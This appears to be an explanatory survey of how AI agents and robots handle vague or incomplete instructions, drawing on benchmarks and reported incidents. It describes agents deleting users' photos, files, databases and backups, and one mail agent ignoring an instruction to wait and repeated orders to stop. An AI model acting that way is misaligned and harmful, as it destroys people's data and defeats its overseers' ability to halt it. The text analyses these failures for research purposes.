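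Conflicts between members of a household are harder to resolve, because each rule may be exactly what its owner wants. If the wife's rule sets the living room to 21 degrees at seven in the evening and her husband's sets it to 18, analysing the rules cannot establish which temperature is right. Even a single rule can cause a dispute. The condition "I am home" usually depends on the location of the rule-maker's phone, so if the wife made the rule, the heater may turn off when she leaves even though her husband is still there. Changing the condition to "somebody is home" would fix that, but she has to think of it, or the assistant has to ask who else lives there.

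Designers can rank the rules so that one always wins, but somebody has to decide the ranking. If the person who installed the system comes first by default, everyone else may find their settings overridden without knowing why. It would be better for the assistant to tell the husband about his wife's rule when he creates his own, so they can agree on a temperature before seven o'clock.

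## Instructions to computers and IT systems

Mistakes on a computer can be harder to undo than mistakes with home appliances. A bedroom left cold by a badly written heating rule will be warm again an hour after somebody notices, but a folder of photographs that an agent has deleted may never come back. An agent can also do more on a computer than in a home. A lamp accepts a handful of commands, whereas an agent with access to a person's files can often run any command that person could, including ones they have never heard of.

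### From "organise my photos" to a delete command

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe the loop in which such agents work. The language model proposes a command, and a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the result. The model uses that result to propose the next command, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. For a request about photos, the first commands will probably list what is on the disk, and later ones will create folders and move files. In a mailbox, the commands search for messages and move them to the archive or the bin. In a database, queries read, change or delete records.

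"Organise my photos" doesn't specify a folder, an order or an operation, so the agent has to choose all three. Sorting by year or by event is a matter of taste, and the user can ask for the other order afterwards. It matters more that the agent keeps every photo and leaves her tax records alone, which she also didn't specify. She would accept almost any arrangement that respected both limits.

The instruction "lose nothing" is stricter than "don't delete anything". Two cameras may each name a photo `IMG_0001.jpg`. If the agent moves both files into the same folder, the second may overwrite the first, and a photo is lost even though the plan contains no delete command.

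Suppose the agent settles on this plan:

1. Copy the loose photos from the desktop into a working folder, `Pictures/temp`.
2. Move each photo from `Pictures/temp` into a folder for its year, such as `Pictures/2024`.
3. Delete `Pictures/temp` and everything in it.

The plan is safe if no file names clash. But if the third line has `Pictures` instead of `Pictures/temp`, the agent deletes the newly sorted photos and every picture that was already there. The computer will run either version without reporting an error. The user never asked for the third line, which only clears up after the other two, so she has no reason to worry about it.

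Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar case from August 2026. A developer made the seemingly safe request for a backup. The agent concluded that it had put the copy in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It was running Unix-style commands on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`, and it apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for the misplaced copy. The path led to the developer's profile folder, and the agent deleted everything in it.

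### Losses that users have reported

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message he found on his return. Claude had deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023 "by accident". It had also found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not yet corrected it. Baude restored everything from the version history in Dropbox, his online storage service.

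The Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo reports that he had never asked Claude to organise or rearrange his files and that the cause is unknown. Claude did check the page references, so it seems to have understood the task and carried it out badly. Without the list of commands, though, nobody can rule out that it decided to tidy the files as part of the job.

In February 2026 the developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a computer's files, to "organize" his wife's desktop. According to Claude's explanation, quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, its script ran a delete command on a folder that was supposed to be separate and empty. The folder was actually the existing "photos" directory, which held 15 years of pictures. They were not in the computer's bin, and at first Davidov couldn't find them in iCloud,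 Apple's online storage. He recovered them after Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores an earlier state. If Claude's explanation is right, the error was in the execution, because the plan was to delete an empty folder.

In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her mailbox. She wrote "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began moving mail to the bin in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

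According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier part of the session, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. If so, the agent still had the task of clearing the inbox but no longer had the condition attached to it. The agent later reported that it had binned and archived hundreds of messages. The press reports don't mention whether she recovered them, although archived mail is not lost and mail services usually keep binned messages for a while.

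In two cases, agents deleted company databases. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. The agent was reportedly working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, and the user meant it to stay there. Nothing in the instruction enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups. This looks like an incomplete reading. Earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by the start-up Replit deleted a business owner's key database. Landymore's one-sentence mention of this case gives too little detail to classify it, because it leaves out the request, the cause and the outcome.

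The agent did not clearly misunderstand the main task in any case where the request is known, so reading the request back to the user would have done little good.

Users can state their limits and still suffer harm. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer lost about 48,000 files in September 2026 after instructing a coding agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to other places on the disk. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files.

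When the agent cleared out the test folder, its command followed the junctions and deleted what they pointed to. In less than two minutes it removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git repository, which held earlier versions the developer might have used to recover the other files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The developer had asked for the right thing and the agent seems to have understood it, so this was a failure of execution. A clearer request would have helped only if it had warned about the junctions, and to give that warning the developer would have had to know about the danger already.

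Nearly all of this comes from users, often as a screenshot with a few lines of comment, and the developer whose case involved junctions has deleted his post. Nobody outside the companies can check what the agents did, and an agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence. We also can't tell from these cases how often such losses happen. TechRadar calls the deletion of whole archives "not that common" and Landymore says such blunders are not uncommon, but neither gives a count. People post about losing a year of notes, but few would post about an agent tidying a desktop without incident, and they can't report a missing file they haven't noticed.

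### Taking details out of software tasks

Researchers can measure how agents respond to gaps in a request by removing known details from it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of real software faults, each with tests that show whether a repair works. A language model shortened every report, keeping the technical terms but losing much of the detail. Agents then worked with the full report, the short report alone, or the short report and a simulated user who knew the full report. The simulated user was another language model, instructed to reveal only what the full report contained.

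When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, every agent repaired more faults than it did with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with full reports, while the older Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Without an explicit prompt, the agents almost never asked for the useful information, although it was available.

In a second experiment, the agents received either a full or a short report and could ask questions. The instructions varied in how strongly they encouraged this. The neutral version allowed the agents to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told them that asking was critical to success.

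| Model | Short report, didn't ask (neutral) | Full report, asked anyway (neutral) | Short report, didn't ask (strong) | Full report, asked anyway (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With strong encouragement, only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repaired software about as well as Sonnet 4. Skill at a task is evidently different from skill at noticing that the task is incomplete.

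The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting the fault wouldn't know, and such questions are of little use to a non-expert.

The shortened reports left out more than most real ones do, because even people who write vague reports tend to paste in an error message, and the shortening removed those messages. The models are also old now, and some may have seen the repairs during training.

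In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work, including office tasks and tasks that use many online services. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task, then ran agents on it to see whether the omission mattered. The agents always failed some tasks, had varying results on others, and reliably inferred the missing information in the rest. The final collection has 285 tasks, including all three types.

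On the 100 tasks that used online services, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with all of the complete requests and 47% of the incomplete ones, or 78% of the incomplete ones when it could ask a simulated user questions. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 100%, 42% and 74%. The size of the drop with incomplete requests depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that these models could do with complete information, and half of the incomplete versions were ones that agents had already failed in every trial. They also counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, which is generous, since a user at home has to live with the first attempt.

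How often the agents asked questions depended on both the model and the kind of work. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and scored 79% with or without the chance to ask. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts at tasks with online services but never on software repairs.

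### Wrong targets and broken limits

Both of these experiments measure whether an agent completes its task, so they would not show that it had also emptied a neighbouring folder. Ji and colleagues designed their test around that kind of damage. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a software project or restarting a service, and based each one on a documented incident or on the known behaviour of a tool. They then varied the wording, using four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two settings for how much harm a mistake could do. This gives 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 requests in all. The computer, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across the versions of each task, so differences in the results come from the wording.

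A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. Depending on the agent, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted ended with a change to the wrong object or a change broader than the task required. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent took no action, the range is roughly 27% to 46%. Most of the models were small. The researchers had also switched off all requests for the user's approval, so these figures apply to agents working without supervision.

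Unclear targets caused by far the most harm. When the request named one object exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with only 8.6% when a phrase like "the old one" fitted several objects. Agents coped better with vague wording about what to do, as long as the target was unique. So "get rid of `Holiday-2019-duplicates`" is probably safer than "please delete the old photos", even though "delete" is more explicit than "get rid of".

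The possible damage, at least as the wording conveyed it, made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of the runs where a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% of those where it would have spread to a shared or live system. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 38% to 45% of its runs and DeepSeek-V4 in under 2%, but more dangerous tasks prompted few extra questions, perhaps because knowing that a task is dangerous doesn't show which fact is missing.

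*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these experiments, deals with unstated limits directly. The team prepared 48 tasks in seven versions. One version stated the goal, the context (such as which file to use) and the limits (rules about what the agent may open or change). The others made one of these either ambiguous or absent. The team ran five models in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. The team checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the limits of the full version, including any it had not been told.

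| Version of the request | Completed | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When instructions leave out the goal, the user finds out because most of the work doesn't get done. Agents that aren't told the limits finish as often as they do with complete instructions, but they break a rule in every task they finish, and a user who looks only at the finished work can't tell. These results are the best evidence so far that the limits people leave unsaid matter more than the words they use.

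The zero should be interpreted with care, however, because the test environments contain tools that give access to protected information, and an agent that hasn't been told of a restriction can easily break it. In one task, opening a forbidden profile counts as a failure even if the agent then sets every permission correctly. Without being told, a human contractor would know to stay out of a file of passwords, but might well open an ordinary-looking profile. The result therefore doesn't prove that agents lack common sense about limits. Still, 98.7% of the runs stayed within the limits when the request stated everything, which suggests that stating the limits is worth the effort.

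Asking would have fixed little of this, because the agents seldom asked when only the limits were missing. An agent that hasn't been told the limits can still carry on, while one without a goal is stuck and has a reason to ask. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the agent's average result on the complete request. This raises the share of full successes from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits are missing.

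The two newer studies of missing details disagree on whether absent information is worse than ambiguous information. Huang and colleagues found fewer successes when information was absent. Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than a deletion, because it led agents to make confident wrong guesses when a missing detail might have prompted them to ask. The studies used different tasks and models, and in the AM-Bench runs agents received no reply to their questions, so noticing a gap did not help them.

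### Questions put to a database

A database request can go wrong even when it changes no data. To answer a question in ordinary language, a model translates it into a query, a formal instruction that selects, sorts and counts records. Pu and colleagues give the example "List top customers", which doesn't say how to rank them. One query sorts customers by money spent and another by number of orders. Both run without an error and return a list of names. A manager who reads the list can't see which rule produced it and may send invitations to the wrong customers.

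Other gaps are just as easy to miss. "Last year" may mean the calendar year or the past twelve months. "Run analysis on the customer table", another of their examples, doesn't specify which database the table is in, and an old copy would give an answer that looks as good as one from the current table. In a deletion request, a missing condition can do the same kind of harm as the wrong path in the photo plan. A query meant to delete customers who closed their accounts before 2020 will delete every customer if the model leaves out that condition.

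The tasks with online services in their experiment come closest to measuring this, because many of the details removed from them were thresholds, filters and similar rules. When such a rule was missing, Opus 4.5 succeeded with 36.7% of the requests, and with 77.5% when it could ask questions. Pu and colleagues excluded the hardest cases, in which the request still makes sense without the missing detail. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves "Find me all users". They filtered out such cases because an agent that returns all users has done what the request said. But an office worker who forgets to mention the ages gets that same list, and no agent could be expected to notice the omission.

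### How an instruction gets lost in a long task

An agent can later lose a limit that the user stated clearly. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at a time, called its context window. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this window must hold both the conversation and all the data the agent handles. When it fills up, the software replaces the older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and some of the content is lost.

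Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox with 50 messages uses 25,000 tokens, so the owner's instruction stays in the window word for word. In a real inbox, the agent fills the window after about 400 messages, and the software then has to summarise those messages and the instruction together. The summary is likely to keep the task, because all the recent commands are about clearing out mail. It may omit a seven-word condition that the owner mentioned once at the start, because none of those commands refer to it.

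Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had used the same workflow successfully on her test inbox for weeks. The fault appears only when the context window is full, so a small inbox could not reveal it. Most people would regard weeks of success as a thorough test, and a non-expert has no way of knowing that mailbox size matters.

The screen also doesn't show that the agent has lost a message. The user can normally still see the message if she scrolls up, so it looks as though the agent has it too, and the agent's replies are as fluent as before. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes an adventure story played with Claude over more than six thousand messages, in a chat that the app condensed at least six times. After one of these condensations, the model picked up the current scene but lacked events from a few scenes earlier, and it filled one of the gaps with a wrong guess. The player noticed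 because they knew the story. An agent managing a mailbox might similarly guess that the owner has already approved the deletions.

Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction is plausible but not certain. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This reply doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting her mail, because her question had just repeated it. Another user on X suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

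Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since they were the newest text in the conversation. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them on until the current batch of commands had finished. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If so, "stop" alone might have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" did not, but she had no reason to look for a fixed command in a system that seemed to accept any wording.

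After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into `MEMORY.md`, a file whose contents survive compaction. An experienced user would have put the rule there at the start. Anyone else would assume that typing a rule into the chat has the same effect as saving it in a file.

### Whose fault is a lost file?

Many readers of these stories blame the user. The post about the 48,000 files drew more than 1,400 responses, and Reddit's automatic summary summed up the consensus as "a major skill issue". The developer should have regularly backed up his work to a remote service such as GitHub. Yue called her own case a rookie mistake. The critics have a good argument, because backups also protect against disk failure, laptop theft and people deleting the wrong folder themselves. Baude lost nothing because Dropbox had kept the earlier versions of his files.

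The argument is weaker when the user is not a developer. Landymore describes completing whole tasks without intervention as one of the industry's core promises, and Fortune contrasts Yue's experience with viral posts about agents that work around the clock. People often accept such an offer because they don't want to deal with folders and settings. To protect themselves, they would have to know that an agent may delete files during a job that has nothing to do with deleting, and that those files may bypass the bin. Even Davidov, a developer, had to learn from Apple's support staff that he could get the photos back. He later advised keeping the agent away from anything "hard to repair", which is sensible, but users can follow this advice only if they know what is hard to repair.

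Having a backup is not always enough either. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them with the database. The developer with the junctions had a history of earlier versions, but it was on the same computer as the files and was lost with them. A copy helps only if the agent can't reach it, so a family that leaves its backup drive plugged in may be no safer than one without a drive. The owner also has to notice the loss while the copy still exists, which is likely for a syllabus due next week but much less likely for one folder of holiday pictures from 2011.

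It is fair to expect a professional who runs an agent on live files to keep a separate copy, but not someone who bought a product to tidy her desktop and has never heard of a junction. The company that sells the product knows far more than she does about how it fails, and could have the agent save a copy before it deletes anything.

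## Instructions to robots

Robots can't back up physical objects before handling them, as software agents can with files. A robot also has to infer more from an instruction than software does. When someone says "bring me that cup", the robot has to work out which cup she means, where it is, which skill to use, how to move, and what to avoid touching on the way.

### From "that cup" to a movement

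A robot can do little with the word "that" unless it can tell where the speaker is and where she is pointing. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, built a system for requests that use such words, including requests that come from behind the robot or concern objects out of its view. The robot, a Toyota model designed to help people at home, had already explored a furnished test home and mapped 114 objects. If its camera can't see the speaker, the robot uses microphones to estimate where the voice came from, then turns to find her eyes and wrist.

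The software then gives each object three probabilities and multiplies them. The first depends on how well the object's label and appearance fit the speaker's words. The second depends on which pointing word she uses, because Japanese, the language of the experiment, has different ones for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. The third depends on how close the object is to a line from her eyes through her wrist.

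Suppose two cups fit the word "cup" equally well, at 0.4 each. The one by the sink gets 0.5 for its region and 0.1 for pointing, so its overall score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. The one on the shelf gets 0.3 and 0.6, so its score is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. The user's pointing identifies the cup on the shelf as the one she wants, which speech alone can't do.

GPT-4o receives pictures of the five highest-scoring objects and either picks one or asks the user one question. Oyama and colleagues tested 30 requests at each of three levels of detail and, for comparison, had a person take the robot's role.

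| Request | Robot, no question | Robot, one question allowed | Person, no question | Person, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

When the request was only "bring me that", even a person picked the wrong object a third of the time, so some of the missing meaning could be obtained only by asking. Asking a question helped the robot less than it helped the person, partly because the robot repeatedly asked what the object was used for, which does little to distinguish two cups. The person may also have noticed where the speaker was looking, which the robot ignored.

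When the speaker was out of view, the robot's overall success fell from 53% to 32% if it didn't turn towards the voice. The robot can also fail because its map is out of date, for example when somebody has moved a cup since the robot explored the room.

The experiment ended once the robot had chosen an object. To bring the cup, the robot would still need to plan the steps, such as driving to the shelf, grasping the cup, carrying it back and handing it over, and choose a movement for each one. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates what a robot should do from how it should do it, which includes the path to take and where to grasp or place the object. "Bring me that cup" specifies only what to do. If the cup is full, the robot has to keep it upright, and if it stands behind a wine glass, the arm has to go around the glass. A camera image may show the glass without showing that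 the cup is full.

Users rarely mention what a robot must not touch, and when they do, the robot may handle the instruction badly. A model that responds mainly to the sight of a glass and the word "glass" might reach for the glass when told to leave it alone. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) treats negated instructions as a separate problem and proposes a training method that doesn't need expensive demonstrations of each prohibition.

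### Planners that call skills

In many robots, a language model plans the task and a set of skills, such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the cup", carries it out. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists SayCan, a 2022 system, as one such design. SayCan's language model estimated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be as the next step, and a separate model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The system multiplied the two estimates for each skill, and the robot ran the skill with the highest result.

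For example, "pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for success, because the cup is in another room. "Go to the kitchen" might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success. Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 for picking up the cup and 0.27 for going to the kitchen, so the robot goes to the kitchen first. The language model contributes general knowledge about fetching cups, and the success estimate accounts for the robot's surroundings.

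In Code as Policies, another early system, the language model wrote a short program that combined the robot's functions for seeing and moving. A program can repeat a step for every cup on a table or move something ten centimetres to the left, which a plain list of skills can't easily express. Mao and colleagues tested newer versions in which a coding agent writes such programs, checks the results through the cameras and revises its approach.

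A person can inspect a plan before the robot moves. If the plan contains `pick_up(blue_mug)` and she wanted the white one, she can see the error, though a non-expert may need the line in plain English. But `pick_up` doesn't show where the robot's fingers will close or what its elbow will pass. The plan can also look correct when a label is wrong. If the vision system has mistaken a sugar bowl for the blue mug, the robot will bring the sugar bowl.

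### Models that map words and images to movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and produces a short sequence of movements. It then takes new images and produces the next sequence. Engineers train the model on demonstrations in which a person guides the robot through a task, each paired with a sentence describing the task, so nobody has to write a separate skill for each object.

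This design gives the user no plan to read. She can see the instruction and watch the arm, but she can't tell which cup the model has selected until the arm is already moving. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces some of a model's internal numbers with those computed for a different instruction, to find where a single word affects the movement. This method is useful to researchers in a laboratory, but it doesn't help someone using a robot in a kitchen.

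Developers can combine the designs by having a planner write short instructions for a vision-language-action model. A person can then read each instruction, but has to trust the model to follow it. When Mao and colleagues compared three such planners, the one that improved the movement models most wrote shorter, simpler instructions, while another often specified which hand to use. They suspect the shorter instructions worked better because they resemble the sentences the movement models saw in training. They examined only ten episodes per planner, and the planners differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

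### How the designs compare

*RobotAgentBench*, from October 2026, tests these designs in 50 simulated layouts based on a room in a real home. One set of tasks measures whether the robot can infer the right object from context, such as a drink that suits the user's preferences. The robot passes if it touches that object. The table gives scores out of 100 for InternVLA-A1.5, a vision-language-action model, alone and combined with a coding agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

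| System | Object from context | Explicit tasks | Recovery from failure | Unexpected changes | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement model alone | 10.8 | 11.3 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 1.0 |
| Planner instructs movement model | 40.0 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 9.1 |
| Planner writes code for all movement | 38.3 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 8.4 |
| Planner uses code and movement model | 73.3 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 50.8 | 15.4 |

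Vision-language-action models on their own generally performed close to random guessing when they had to infer which object was meant. Adding a planner helped because it could turn "something without caffeine" into an instruction that named a bottle.

But these scores depend on movement as well as understanding, since a robot that picks the right drink but can't reach it also fails. The coding agent's score for inferring objects rose from 38.3 to 63.3 after ten rounds in which it improved its own movement tools and gathered experience. Better tools shouldn't make a model much better at inferring preferences, so many of its earlier failures were probably failures to reach the object. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, scored 80.0 with code alone.

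InternVLA-A1.5, a movement model, handled surprises better alone than any of the three coding agents that relied on code, even though their design was the most readable. In these tests, somebody moved a coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it, or the lighting changed. But none of the other movement models scored above 21.6.

Mao and colleagues also ran some of the tasks on a real robot. The coding agent's score for inferring objects hardly changed, from 45.8 in simulation to 44.2 on the robot, but its score on open-ended requests fell from 8.7 to 6.0. Non-experts would want to make requests of this kind, such as preparing dinner or tidying a room. At present the robot usually gets stuck. In one case it repeated a single step until time ran out, a failure the user can at least see.

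### When there is nothing right to do

People sometimes give robots impossible instructions without realizing it. *VLN-NF* (2026) cites an experiment in which people misremembered where an object was in about one of every seven trials. A man who asks a robot to fetch his glasses from the bedroom may have left them by the bath. The robot can't tell from the doorway, because the glasses could be behind a lamp, so it has to search the room before reporting them missing. But giving a navigation model the option to answer "not found" can make it stop searching too early.

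*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists reasons other than a missing object for a robot not to act on an instruction: the action is physically impossible, the robot lacks the ability, the instruction contradicts itself, or the request is already fulfilled, such as closing a drawer that is shut.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot would stay still when it had no task it could carry out. In a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, they started six trained models from the same 200 arrangements of objects and changed only the instruction. A robot counted as staying still if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved its hand less than five centimetres.

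| Model | Did the requested task | Did some task with an empty instruction | Did some task when told "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained for the study | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

No model stayed still in any run under these conditions. Without an instruction, SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. Given requests such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", the two GR00T models completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with a completed task. Some developers also remove the moments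 when the robot isn't moving, so the data contain no examples of waiting.

Lost commands and overheard conversation make empty or meaningless instructions quite likely in a home, and these models respond to any input with movement.

These models do not ignore language altogether. When Jang and colleagues gave the GR00T models the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) seems to show the opposite. A model trained to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx", and it grasped at the usual spot after the researchers had taken the bottle away.

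The results are compatible because the tests differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. If a certain arrangement of objects always goes with one task, a model can learn to identify the task from the picture alone. In the kitchen with ten tasks, it needs the words to choose between them. A home robot trained on one job per room could therefore appear to follow instructions for months, and its owner wouldn't find out that it wasn't using her words until she asked for something else.

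In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested a wider range of faulty requests. They altered ordinary simulated tasks in 1,413 ways, for example by naming an absent object or making an instruction contradict itself. Eight models still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs. Some of these completions might be welcome. If a user asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right, most people would bring that one. But π0.5 also completed the original task in 76.8% of the runs in which the instruction named an object that matched nothing in the scene.

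Hou and colleagues then looked at runs in which a model failed the faulty task but had succeeded at the valid version from the same starting position. These failures were not necessarily refusals, though a user might assume they were. The hand still moved toward the original target, on average covering 59% to 74% as much of the distance as in the successful run, depending on the model. The first 20 movements also stayed close to the successful path, but this is weaker evidence, since two arms that start from the same place can't be far apart after 20 small movements. Hou and colleagues don't claim that every failure was an attempt.

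Telling the models to be careful did little good. Hou and colleagues added an instruction to check whether the request made sense, which for two of the models mainly lowered success on valid tasks, by 20 and 39 percentage points. Jang and colleagues tried "if no task is given do not move", but none of the six models stayed still, and the instruction cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary requests from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models treat the extra sentence as part of the task description.

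Retraining worked better, but only for some inputs. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T on examples that paired empty or meaningless instructions with staying still. It then completed no tasks in 1,800 runs with such instructions. When a request named an object that wasn't there, however, it still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, because such a request looks like a normal one. These tests were simulated, and nobody had trained the models to reject impossible requests. Hou and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to detect false assumptions and reply with a correction, so acting on impossible requests isn't inevitable.

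### Ambiguous tasks and personal habits

*AmbiK* provides 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version that differ in one detail. In one pair, the clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one is to pour it into "a mug", although there is also a glass mug. Researchers can use the pairs to test whether a system becomes less certain when only that detail is removed.

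The collection sorts the ambiguous tasks by what a helpful robot should do. In 42% of them, the right choice depends on the person's taste, so the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense should be enough, for example when someone wants bread toasted and there is a toaster. The other 15.5% involve safety, where asking an obvious question is more acceptable than usual.

Most of the methods tested, including KnowNo, which asks when several actions remain plausible, either almost always asked for help or almost never did. The newest language models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current ones may do better. The scores for telling the two versions apart are hard to use because the text of *AmbiK* puts all but one method below 10%, while its table puts several between 15% and 44%. The robot receives only a written list of objects, so the test does not cover errors in vision.

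People's preferences often stay the same, and a robot could learn them by watching. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) describe a robot that compares the tasks a person does herself with those she gives to the robot. It rates each task on 15 demands, such as bending down, lifting and memory, and estimates which demands she prefers to hand over. When she says something vague, the robot lists possible tasks and scores each one on its relevance to what she has been doing and on her preference. It multiplies the two scores and suggests the tasks with the highest results.

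In three test scenarios, the user stood at the washing machine and said "help me with the laundry". The robot most often offered to fetch a garment from the top of the dryer for a user who had been asking for help with high shelves, to pick up a sock for one who had avoided bending, and to bring the detergent for one who had avoided heavy lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions suited both the user's habits and the job of starting the machine. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the user's habits in seven of the ten high-shelf trials and six of the ten heavy-lifting trials.

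These trials used recorded videos and no outside users, and the research team judged the suggestions. Generating the options took about a minute, longer than most people would need to pick up the sock themselves. Using less computation cut this to 20 to 24 seconds, but good suggestions became less frequent. Some suggestions were impossible, such as putting the detergent on top of a washer that had a dryer stacked on it.

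A person's habits can also mislead the system. A woman may lift the basket herself because her physiotherapist told her to, or ask for help only while her back hurts. The system adapts by using the past week's behaviour, but it would still take some days to detect that she had recovered. It offers a task and waits for her choice, so she can reject a wrong guess before it leads to an accident such as a broken jar.

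### Hazards in the request and hazards in the plan

Some requests are dangerous as worded, such as "heat the soup in the metal bowl" when the robot would use a microwave. Other requests are harmless, but the robot can create a danger in carrying them out. In one of the safety tasks in *AmbiK*, the robot has to heat chicken wings and must choose a microwave-safe plate from several. A filter that examines only the user's words would pass this request even if the robot went on to choose an unsafe plate.

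Most methods predicted the intended action less well on these safety tasks than on clear ones. This is limited evidence about danger, because the score depends on whether the answer contains certain expected words, and a wrong plate counts the same whether it would melt or is just the wrong size. The task also supplies the list of plates, whereas a real robot would have to work out from a camera image what each plate is made of.

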